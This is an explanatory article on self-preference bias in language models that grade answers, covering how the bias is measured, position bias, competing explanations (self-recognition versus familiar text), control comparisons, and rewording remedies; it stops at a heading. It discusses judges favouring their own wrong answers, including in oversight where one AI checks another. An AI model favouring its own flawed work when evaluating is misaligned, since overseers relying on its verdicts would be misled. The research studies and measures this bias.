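# Reducing self-preference in language models that judge their own answers

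## How a model judges its own answers, and what counts as self-preference

Self-preference is the tendency of a large language model, when it acts as a judge, to choose its own answer over another's more often than the quality of the two answers warrants. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also used these models to grade text, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Sometimes the judge wrote one of the texts it is grading. Researchers have tried to reduce the resulting bias by rewording the answers, altering the judge's internal activations while it runs, changing its instructions, concealing who wrote each answer, or having other models judge instead.

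### The pairwise comparison and its uses

Much of the research uses pairwise comparisons. The judge receives a question and two answers, usually labelled A and B, and is asked which is better. Many set-ups also allow a tie. Researchers either record the verdict or use the probabilities that the model assigned to "A" and "B", which give a preference between 0 and 1.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such verdicts could substitute for human ones. On MT-Bench, the paper's set of 80 two-turn questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the votes in which neither side called a tie, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. *Judging the Judges* (2026) credits MT-Bench with popularising the method, which later benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard adopted.

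Developers also use verdicts in training. A developer can have a model write two answers, ask a judge to pick the better one, and use the choice as a reward signal, so that the model learns to write more like the winner. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two further uses: self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own draft, and oversight, in which one AI system checks another's work. On a leaderboard, a biased judge inflates the score of whichever model most resembles it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) points out that the bias can grow in training, because the model keeps learning from its own feedback.

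### Why a high rate of self-choice proves nothing

Suppose a strong model compares its own answers with a weak model's and picks its own in 90 comparisons out of 100. Its answers may really have been better in those 90 cases, and then those verdicts would be correct. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) criticize early tests of self-preference for not separating a judge's preference for its own text from the quality of that text.

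Zheng and colleagues had already compared models' judgments with human votes. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the human voters did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured certain other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers called the effect "self-enhancement bias" and concluded that their data could not show whether it existed. They wrote that a controlled test would be hard to build because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

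What such a test needs is a reference label, an independent verdict on which answer is better. There are three usual sources:

- An answer key. Chen and colleagues used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, and when scoring the judges they kept only the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct.
- People. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took the votes of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots.
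- A panel of uninvolved models. For open-ended tasks Roytburg and colleagues used the majority vote of three models that were neither judges nor contestants, and they warn that such a panel may have biases of its own.

An answer key is the most reliable of these, but it exists only for questions with a right answer, and people often want a judge for questions without one.

When a reference label shows which of two answers is better, self-preference can be divided into two kinds. It is legitimate when the judge chooses its own answer and that answer is better, and harmful (Roytburg and colleagues say "illegitimate") when the judge chooses its own answer although the other is better. The legitimate rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer, counting only pairs where that answer is better. The harmful rate is the same share, counting only pairs where the judge's answer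 is worse.

### The decomposition

Roytburg and colleagues define the bias as the rate at which the judge chooses itself minus the rate at which it should. Call the second quantity Acc: how often the judge's answer really is better. The judge's self-choices come partly from pairs it deserved to win and partly from pairs it deserved to lose, so

self-choice rate = Acc × legitimate rate + (1 − Acc) × harmful rate.

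Subtracting Acc from both sides and rearranging gives

bias = (1 − Acc) × harmful rate − Acc × (1 − legitimate rate).

The bias is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks its own answer, minus the share in which it wrongly rejects it. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60% of pairs, and the judge picks its own answer in 90% of those pairs (the legitimate rate) and in 40% of the rest (the harmful rate). It then picks its own answer rightly in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of all pairs and wrongly in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a total of 70%. It wrongly rejects its own answer in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. The bias is therefore 16 − 6 = 10 percentage points, the difference between how often it picks its own answer (70%) and how often that answer is better (60%).

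Wataoka and colleagues published counts for GPT-4 that allow the same sum on real data:

| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 pairs, so Acc is about 0.88. The legitimate rate is 1,852 out of 1,960, or 94%, and the harmful rate is 160 out of 278, or 58%. Yet the bias is only 2.3 points, because GPT-4's answer seldom deserved to lose and its 108 errors against itself offset most of the 160 in its own favour. Wataoka and colleagues report a much larger figure, 0.520, on their own metric. It is the judge's accuracy on pairs where its answer deserved to win minus its accuracy on pairs where its answer deserved to lose, which equals the sum of the legitimate and harmful rates minus one.

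The same set of votes therefore yields 58%, 2.3 points or 0.52, and all three figures are correct. The net bias seems the right figure for measuring how far a judge inflates its own place on a leaderboard. For oversight, the harmful rate matters more, because the danger is that the judge approves its own bad work.

Chen and colleagues found that the two differ widely in strong models. When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Alibaba model they tested as a judge, chose its own solution to a mathematics problem over another model's, that choice was correct about 97% of the time. When its own solution was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own in 86% of cases. Strong models write few wrong answers, so the 86% figure comes from a small number of problems. The paper's "legitimate self-preference ratio" is the first figure, the share of self-choices that are correct. It differs from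 the legitimate rate in the decomposition, and in the worked example above it would be 54/70, or 77%.

Neither the harmful rate nor the net bias can show that a judge favors an answer because the judge wrote it. A judge that picks at random from every pair has no preference, but its harmful rate is 50%. If its own answers are better in only 20% of the pairs, its net bias is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, or 30 points. Roytburg and colleagues attribute much of the measured bias simply to judges' uncertainty.

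### Position bias and the order swap

A judge may also favour the first or second answer regardless of its content, which is easy to confuse with self-preference. A judge that always votes for the first answer will appear to prefer its own answer every time if the experimenter always puts that answer first, and to have no self-preference if the experimenter alternates the order.

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed judges the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. The test was severe because the two answers were often nearly indistinguishable. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is most pronounced when the answers are close in quality.

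Newer judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, showing each pair of answers in both orders, and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. The study switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so those models might do better in ordinary use. The effect of order also depends on the material being judged. The difference for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.041 in this study, but *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a collection of summaries, found 908 pairs on which the order affected that model's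 verdict. Haiku chose the second summary both times on 794 of those pairs and the first summary both times on one.

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. Studies combine the two verdicts differently. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. Chen and colleagues do the same, except that if one verdict is a tie and the other is decisive, the decisive one stands. Panickssery and colleagues and Wataoka and colleagues average the judge's probabilities. The choice affects how much self-preference a study finds. If a judge gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 in first place and 0.3 in second, the result is a tie under Zheng and colleagues' rule, while averaging gives 0.6, a mild preference for its own answer.

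Repeating the question with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the worst position bias in Norman and colleagues' study, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 because it kept choosing the same position. The flip rate, the share of a judge's decisions that change under an intervention, reveals more when the intervention is swapping the order of the answers. The median flip rate under this swap across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct labels.

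*JudgeLM* (2023) calls swapping the order of the answers a compromise, because it doubles the cost and leaves the judge's underlying bias unchanged. It instead trains a judge on examples in both orders. With a weak judge, discarding verdicts that change with the order also removes most of the data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of 1,120 sampled pairs when the order changed, compared with 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Still, swapping is easy to set up, and *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes it as widely adopted where verdicts on pairs serve as reward signals. Swapping corrects only for a preference for one position, so a judge that prefers its own text in both orders will continue to do so.

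### The first explanation: the judge recognises its own text

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They define self-recognition as a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others, and note that the term doesn't imply that the model has any notion of self. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise them. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, with one written by itself and the other by another model or a person. In one condition it chose the better summary, and in the other it tried to identify the one it had written.

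GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could reliably distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all tended to prefer their own summaries, but reversing the order of the summaries reversed the preference in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2, so the researchers used averaged probabilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further) to identify their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles. Recognition rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with it. The effect carried over from one news collection to the other.

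To check this result, the team trained more copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies showed the same relationship between recognition and preference scores. Training might also have improved the summaries, which would justify a judge's preference for them, so the team compared summaries from before and after training. The judges slightly preferred the earlier ones. Finally, the team labelled the summaries with their authors and switched the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary had their own name on it. Switching the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

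The paper calls this initial evidence of a causal link, which seems right. Both scores measure how confidently a model answers a question about a pair, and fine-tuning made the models more confident in general, so something other than recognition may have moved the two scores together. The study also had no reference labels, so its evidence that the preference was undeserved is indirect. When two models judge the same pairs, each containing one summary from each model, their preferences for their own summaries add up to more than one. On some pairs, then, each model must prefer its own summary, and they cannot both be right. To test the causal link, the paper proposes paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognises it and checking whether the preference goes away.

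### The second explanation: the judge likes familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues offer an account in which authorship plays no part. It rests on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. To compute it, take the probability that the model assigned to each token given everything before it, average the negative logarithms, and raise *e* to that average:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ), where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ the probability of the i-th.

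A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, and if the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. A text with low perplexity is one that the model might well have produced, and a model's own answers tend to have low perplexity.

The team sorted pairs of Chatbot Arena answers by the difference in their perplexity to the judge, then compared how often the judge and the human voters picked the first of the two. Most of the six judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable text, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. The team then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For four of the six judges, the results for the two groups were nearly the same, so at equal perplexity it made little difference whether the judge had written the text.

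If that holds generally, self-preference is a by-product of a preference for familiar text. But the perplexity test left out GPT-4, which had by far the strongest bias on the team's metric, because OpenAI does not release the necessary probabilities. The team later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which favored low perplexity more than people do, but the comparison included none of their own answers. And oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four judges with an exaggerated preference for low perplexity, slightly underrated its own answers, which is hard to explain if that preference causes self-preference.

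The two explanations call for different remedies. If recognition is the cause, removing signs of authorship should help, as Panickssery and colleagues recommend. If familiarity is the cause, hiding the author's name changes nothing, because the text is as probable as before, and answers by similar models will benefit too. Wataoka and colleagues suggest pooling several judges and giving less weight to any judge for which the text is unusually predictable. Rewording an answer could reduce self-preference under either explanation, so its success would not show which one is right. Neither explanation covers shared belief, in which a judge prefers an answer because it states the conclusion the judge itself would reach.

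One correction aimed at familiarity predates both papers. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) studied judges that score one text at a time. They measured the correlation between how much a judge overrated a text, compared with human scores, and the probability it assigned to that text. A correlation of 0 would mean no bias, and 1 would mean the strongest possible bias. They then picked the eight training examples that showed the bias most clearly, replaced the judge's scores with human ones, and put the examples in the prompt. The comparison prompt contained eight randomly chosen examples.

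On a task of turning structured data into sentences, the correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama2-13B but only from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's corrected scores also agreed more closely with human scores, with the correlation between the two rising from 0.48 to 0.58. In grammar correction the changes were smaller, and few were statistically significant. The team had to use Llama2-13B's probabilities in place of GPT-3.5's, which may make the GPT-3.5 figures less precise. They did not test whether the prompt made a judge less partial to its own answers, and left the connection to self-preference for future work.

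## How much of the measured bias is real

In mathematics, the harmful rate covers only problems that the judge failed to solve. A model that cannot solve a problem will often be bad at telling a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Some of its mistaken votes will go to its own answer simply because that answer is one of the two options. Roytburg and colleagues compare the judge to a student who could not answer an exam question and then sees the same question as multiple choice. The student may guess or rely on a superficial cue.

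Chen and colleagues had already found that harmful self-preference persists particularly on problems the judge itself had answered poorly. Their answer key cannot show whether the judge would also have chosen the wrong answer if another model had written it.

### The control comparison

Roytburg and colleagues test this by running the comparison again with another model's losing answer in place of the judge's. They call the method the Evaluator Quality Baseline. For each question it has five steps:

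1. Take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to the reference label.
2. Show the judge those two answers, in both orders, and average the probability that it gives to its own.
3. Find another model whose answer to the same question also lost to that reference answer. Its answer is the substitute.
4. Show the judge the substitute and the reference answer, and record the probability that it gives to the substitute. If several models qualify, average over all of them.
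5. Subtract the substitute's probability from the probability in step 2.

In symbols, if s(x, a, r) is the probability that the judge votes for answer a over the reference answer r on question x, then

Δs(x) = s(x, judge's own answer, r) − s(x, substitute, r).

The mean of Δs over all the questions is the surplus, meaning the extra support that the judge gives to a losing answer when the answer is its own. The question, the reference answer and the judge stay the same, so the difficulty of the question should affect both probabilities alike. A paired t-test then compares the surplus with its standard error:

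t = mean(Δs) / √(Var(Δs)/N), where N is the number of questions.

Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.60 and gives two substitutes 0.55 and 0.45. The substitutes average 0.50, so Δs is 0.10. If Δs also averages 0.10 over 100 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is 0.04 and t is 2.5, which is statistically significant. With only 25 questions, the standard error would be 0.08 and t would be 1.25, which is not significant.

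The test is one-sided. Its null hypothesis is that the judge favors its own losing answers no more than it favors the substitutes, so a judge that clearly prefers other models' wrong answers gets a p-value close to 1.

Roytburg and colleagues rebuilt four earlier studies and applied the test to 37,448 pairs, using 16 models and nine datasets. They took mathematics problems (MATH500), programming tasks (MBPP+) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) from Chen and colleagues, where 11 judges were each paired with seven reference models. *Beyond the Surface*, by Chen, Wang and colleagues, had used the verdicts of uninvolved models as a stand-in for quality, and provided data on open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval), truthfulness and translation from German. The news summaries came from Panickssery and colleagues, whose study had no reference labels, so the team generated labels with OpenAI's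 GPT-5.2. The last dataset was QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test that Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng had used in an experiment on rewording answers.

### What was left after the control

The rows below come from the paper's results. The third column is the harmful rate, which here means the average probability that the judge gave to its own losing answers. The fourth is the surplus in percentage points. The number in a model's name is usually its size in billions of parameters.

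| Dataset | Judge | Harmful rate (%) | Surplus (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7 | −12.6 | 210 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 0.3 | 145 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9 | 2.8 | 173 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| QuALITY | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | −6.5 | 2,259 |
| QuALITY | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5 | −7.6 | 2,341 |
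| QuALITY | Llama-4-Scout | 35.3 | 6.5 | 2,146 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3 | 11.9 | 873 |
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

The surplus is a difference between two rates, so it does not measure the harmful rate that remains. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 35.5% and other models' wrong answers roughly 35.2%, so authorship made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-72B gave 62.0% to its own wrong answers and about 42.7% to other models'. Both judges were often wrong, but only Qwen2.5-72B substantially favoured its own wrong answers.

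The harmful rate is a poor guide to which judges are biased toward their own answers. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest harmful rate of the eight judges, almost exactly the 50% expected from random choice, but no surplus. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest harmful rate and the second-largest surplus. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B ranked near the bottom by harmful rate but at the top by surplus.

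Larger models tend to have larger surpluses. Among the Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU, the surplus rises with every step in size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model through 10.3, 12.9 and 17.1 to 19.3 for the 72B. It also rises with size among the Llama judges, starting from well below zero. The MMLU results are fairly consistent across opponents. Qwen2.5-72B had a positive surplus and Llama-3.2-3B a negative one against all seven reference models. In mathematics the results depend more on the opponent. Llama-3.3-70B's surplus ranged from −31.7 points against one reference model to 15.7 against another. Strong judges make so few mistakes on MATH500 that some of these averages come from a few dozen questions or fewer.

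The surplus also varied by type of task. On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges had a surplus at or below zero (the paper's table shows seven, though its text gives five). On MMLU, seven of the 11 kept a statistically significant surplus. All six results for translation and truthfulness stayed significant, with surpluses between 3 and 12 points.

### Reading the 89.6% figure

Roytburg and colleagues summarize these results with one number, 89.6%, but describe it in several ways. In the body of the paper, they write that judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference and that only 10.4% exceeds the control. In the conference version of the abstract, they write that the 51% of examples that stay significant cover 89.6% of the total self-preference, which is close to the opposite claim. In their summary for lay readers, they write that 89.6% of reported instances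 lack the mark of true self-preference, which cannot be right if about half the experiments still show it.

The results table supports the wording in the body. For each experiment (one judge on one dataset), it lists the percentage by which the surplus falls short of the harmful rate. Those percentages average 89.5% over the 50 experiments outside news summarisation, so the headline figure is almost certainly this average, allowing for rounding.

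In this average, an experiment where the judge prefers other models' wrong answers to its own counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets another judge's real bias. If those experiments count as exactly 100%, the average reduction falls to about 85%, and about 15% of the measured bias remains. The percentages also treat the whole harmful rate as the starting bias, including the part that random voting would produce. Qwen2.5-72B's 19-point surplus on MMLU therefore counts as a 69% reduction in the average, which understates it.

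Over the same 50 experiments, judges gave their own losing answers an average probability of 38.8% and the substitutes about 34.0%, a surplus of 4.8 percentage points. The surplus is significant in 28 of all 54 experiments, where chance alone would produce two or three. Most of what earlier studies counted as harmful self-preference seems to be ordinary bad judging. The rest is small on average but large in some judges, mostly the bigger ones.

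### Whether the substitutes are a fair match

Two answers can both lose to the same reference answer and still differ greatly in quality. One wrong solution may contain a single slip near the end, while another makes no sense from the first line. The control subtracts too much, and may hide a real bias, if the substitutes are better than the judge's own losing answers, and it subtracts too little if they are worse.

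Unequal substitutes could affect the trend with size. A weak judge's substitutes come mostly from stronger models, whose mistakes are probably more convincing than its own, while a strong judge's come mostly from weaker models. This could push small judges' surpluses below zero and raise large judges' surpluses, even if small and large judges treat their own text the same way.

In their defence, Roytburg and colleagues compared each judge's win rate against the reference models with the average win rate of the models that supplied its substitutes. The two rates are close and correlate at 0.85. They argue that a much stronger model would rarely fail on the same questions as the judge and so would supply few substitutes. This is reasonable evidence that the judge and the substitute models are similar in overall ability, but it doesn't establish that their individual answers are similar in quality.

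The match looks weakest for the news summaries. GPT-4's substitutes came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, which are all newer than GPT-4. If their losing summaries were better than GPT-4's losing summaries, GPT-4 would have been right to favour them, and its surplus of −22.8 points would be weak evidence about self-preference. The result is still evidence against attributing GPT-4's votes for its own summaries to self-preference, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

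#### Matching on the same wrong answer

A judge may also favour its own answer because it still believes that answer is correct. A reader commenting on the forum post where Panickssery and colleagues presented their paper pointed out that judging an answer implicitly means answering the question oneself and then cross-checking. Two copies of one model will tend to agree, as will one person on two different days. For example, a judge may have wrongly chosen C on a multiple-choice question where the substitute wrongly chose D. If the judge still believes C, it will favour that answer regardless of who wrote it, and the surplus will include that preference.

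An appendix reports results for two stricter ways of choosing substitutes. One keeps only substitutes with the same final answer as the judge, so that just the reasoning differs. The other keeps only answers from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table gives the surplus in points, averaged over MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | Any losing answer | Same wrong answer | Two closest models |
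|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Gemma-2-27B (Google) | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | 3.2 (3.8) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.2 (1.4) | −4.8 (2.1) | −6.1 (1.0) |

When the substitute reached the same wrong answer, the two large Qwen judges and Llama-3.3-70B still showed surpluses of about 8 to 13 points, each at least three standard errors above zero. Agreement with the final answer therefore does not explain their preference. The judges may recognise their own text, favour familiar wording, or accept the reasoning because they would reason the same way. This test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

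Matching on ability has a bigger effect. It leaves only one of the 11 judges, Qwen2.5-72B, with a surplus more than two standard errors above zero, and only barely. Part of the large judges' apparent bias may come from comparing their mistakes with those of weaker models. But this matching also makes the standard errors about twice as large, so a real bias of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

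Roytburg and colleagues conclude that their results hold whichever way they choose the substitutes, and they count two judges whose surplus changes sign. The appendix table shows four that change sign under at least one alternative, though most of these surpluses are small. Its figures for the ordinary control also don't match the main results. For instance, Gemma-2-27B has a positive surplus on all three datasets in the main results but an average of −6.8 in the appendix. The appendix is decent evidence that the largest judges have some real self-preference, but weak evidence of exactly how much.

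#### Substitutes from the judge's own family

If a judge also favours answers from other models in its family, using those models as substitutes would make it look less biased than it is, because some of the same preference would be subtracted. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by excluding every substitute from the judge's own family. The mean surplus rose from 2.0 points to 2.3, a very small change in the expected direction. An average over all judges could still hide a larger family preference in a few of them. The two-closest-models result for Qwen2.5-72B could also understate its bias, since the models closest to it in accuracy may well include another Qwen model.

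#### Reference labels on open-ended tasks

Everything above depends on correctly identifying the worse answer in each comparison. A panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the open-ended tasks. Any two of these models agreed with a kappa between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some labels are therefore probably wrong. When a label wrongly marks the judge's own answer as worse, the judge's correct vote for that answer is counted as harmful self-preference. The control cancels such errors only if they are equally common among the substitutes. Roytburg and colleagues recommend human labels for future work.

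### Uncertainty in the votes

If confusion causes most of these errors, judges should be about as unsure when their own answer is in the pair as when it isn't. Roytburg and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy. For a judge that votes for an answer with probability p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The judge's entropy is 1 when it is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. On questions where the judge's own answer had lost, its entropy when judging that answer correlated at 0.85 with its entropy when judging substitute answers. Roytburg and colleagues infer that removing the judge's own answer does not change its confidence, and that narcissism is therefore unlikely to cause the uncertainty.

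The entropy correlation is weaker evidence than the control comparison. Entropy is the same for p and 1 − p, so a judge that chooses a substitute answer with 20% probability and its own equally bad answer with 80% probability has an entropy of 0.72 in both cases. Even a complete swing in its own favour could leave the entropy unchanged. A high correlation shows only that judges who are unsure in one condition tend to be unsure in the other. The team, which calls the analysis preliminary, also compared questions the judge had lost with questions it had won. Judges were more uncertain on the lost questions in 41 of 56 experiments, but the size of that gap correlated only weakly with the harmful rate (0.25).

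### Other controls

All the judges in these experiments belong to model generations from 2025 or earlier. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models with a different control, keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. The models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. A judge's bias is the average rank the other seven judges gave its answer minus the rank it gave that answer itself.

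All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's would have missed much of this. Qwen 3.8 27B did so only 18.8% of the time because its answers were the weakest, but it still placed them higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 did so 99.4% of the time, mostly with good reason, since the panel as a whole also ranked it first by a wide margin.

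Holding the answer constant removes any difference in quality, which substitutes can't guarantee. But without reference labels, nobody knows whose ranking is right. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their review by physicians, and a judge may rank its own answer highly because the same medical opinions shaped both the answer and the ranking. The method therefore can't separate self-preference from the effect of those shared opinions, which may be one reason it finds bias everywhere while Roytburg and colleagues find it in about half their experiments. The newer models may also be more biased, as the trend with size would suggest.

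Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether an answer met a specific requirement that a program could check. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed failing answers from models outside its family. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instruction-following tasks, most of the 12 judges had ratios slightly above 1, and the difference was significant for only two. On programming tasks, eight had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's reached 20.

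Differences in question difficulty, the original confound, probably account for part of GPT-5's high ratio. The formula pools all of a model's failures without pairing them by question. GPT-5 fails mostly on hard problems, where its mistakes are hard to spot, while weaker models also fail on easy ones. GPT-5 also judged 97% of the requirements correctly, so a ratio of 20 can result from a very low error rate on other models' code. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference persists when they control for difficulty.

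Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of generated text, so that writing style could not reveal the author. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. A small effect in the opposite direction remained after the team controlled for quality and for how strict each judge was. This fits the view that self-preference in blind judging depends on something in the text itself.

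### Testing a remedy with and without the control

A remedy can lower the harmful rate without reducing self-preference. Suppose a judge gives its own wrong answers a probability of 60% and other models' wrong answers 50%, a surplus of 10 points. Changing its instructions might make it more careful in general and reduce these figures to 45% and 35%, which lowers the harmful rate by 15 points but leaves the surplus at 10. Hiding some feature of the judge's own text might instead reduce the 60% to 50% and leave the figure for other models unchanged. The harmful rate then falls by only 10 points, but the self-preference is gone. If a study reported only the harmful rate, the change of instructions would appear to be the better remedy.

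That ranking may be fine for someone who only wants fewer bad verdicts, since a more careful judge is useful whatever causes its errors. The cause matters more when the aim is to compare models fairly, because a judge with a 10-point surplus still skews the result in its own favour. It also matters for deciding whether a method that works on one judge will work on another. Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues retested it under the control, the benefit was inconsistent.

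Methods that alter a judge's internal activations also need examples of biased verdicts, and Roytburg and colleagues warn that uncontrolled examples may target the wrong behaviour. In their data, most of the harmful votes would have gone to another model's wrong answer too, so a correction built from all of them would mostly address confusion rather than self-preference. A judge like Llama-3.2-3B is already more likely to choose other models' wrong answers on MMLU than its own, so pushing it further from its own text could make its verdicts worse.

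The control requires answers from several other models to every question, a reference label for each answer, and extra runs of the judge. This takes little extra work for most benchmarks with an answer key, because the labels come from the key and other models' answers are easy to generate. For open-ended tasks, where people most often want a judge, it requires collecting more human or model verdicts of uncertain quality.

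## Rewording the answers so the judge cannot recognise its own

To test the recognition hypothesis, Panickssery and colleagues proposed rewording a model's text until the model no longer recognised it. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried two versions of this, as a remedy as well as a test. They changed only the text that the judge reads, so the method also works with commercial models whose internals are closed to outsiders. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer slightly reduced its harmful self-preference. Having the judge rewrite its rival's answer in the judge's own style made the bias worse, even though it should have removed far more of the clues to authorship.

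### The reading task and the filtering

QuALITY, the reading test in these experiments, uses passages averaging about 4,200 words from fiction and magazine articles. Each question has four options, and human annotators supplied the answer key. Mahbub and Feng used the 2,086 questions in the test's validation set. Each model read the passage and the question, picked an option and gave a short reason for it. A judge then received the passage, the question and two such answers, and had to say which answer was correct.

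Feng (2025), in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, gives an example in which two models explain how a ship in the story "The Starbusters" navigated through an alien cosmos. One answers that the crew calculated the route, citing a character's astrogation and the crew's efforts to plot a course. The other answers that the crew sighted alien stars, citing a mention of this in the text. The answers differ in their conclusions as well as their wording.

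The five main judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-4-Scout and Llama-4-Maverick from Meta, Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek. Mahbub and Feng asked for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers, and discarded it if the two results disagreed. They also discarded pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, so they could check every remaining verdict against the answer key. In the "harmful cases", where the judge's answer is wrong and the rival's is right, the judge's accuracy is 100% minus its harmful rate.

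The order filter removes many verdicts that depended on position, so these figures should be less affected by guessing than averaged probabilities are. It also removes more verdicts from the smaller judges, which were less consistent, and leaves each judge with a somewhat different set of pairs.

Larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell more when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 was a better judge than Llama-4-Scout overall, yet it did worse than both Llama 4 models in these cases. It picked its own answer in 73% of pairs, but that answer was better in 66%, a net bias of 7 points. The weaker models underrated their own answers.

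### Recognition and preference

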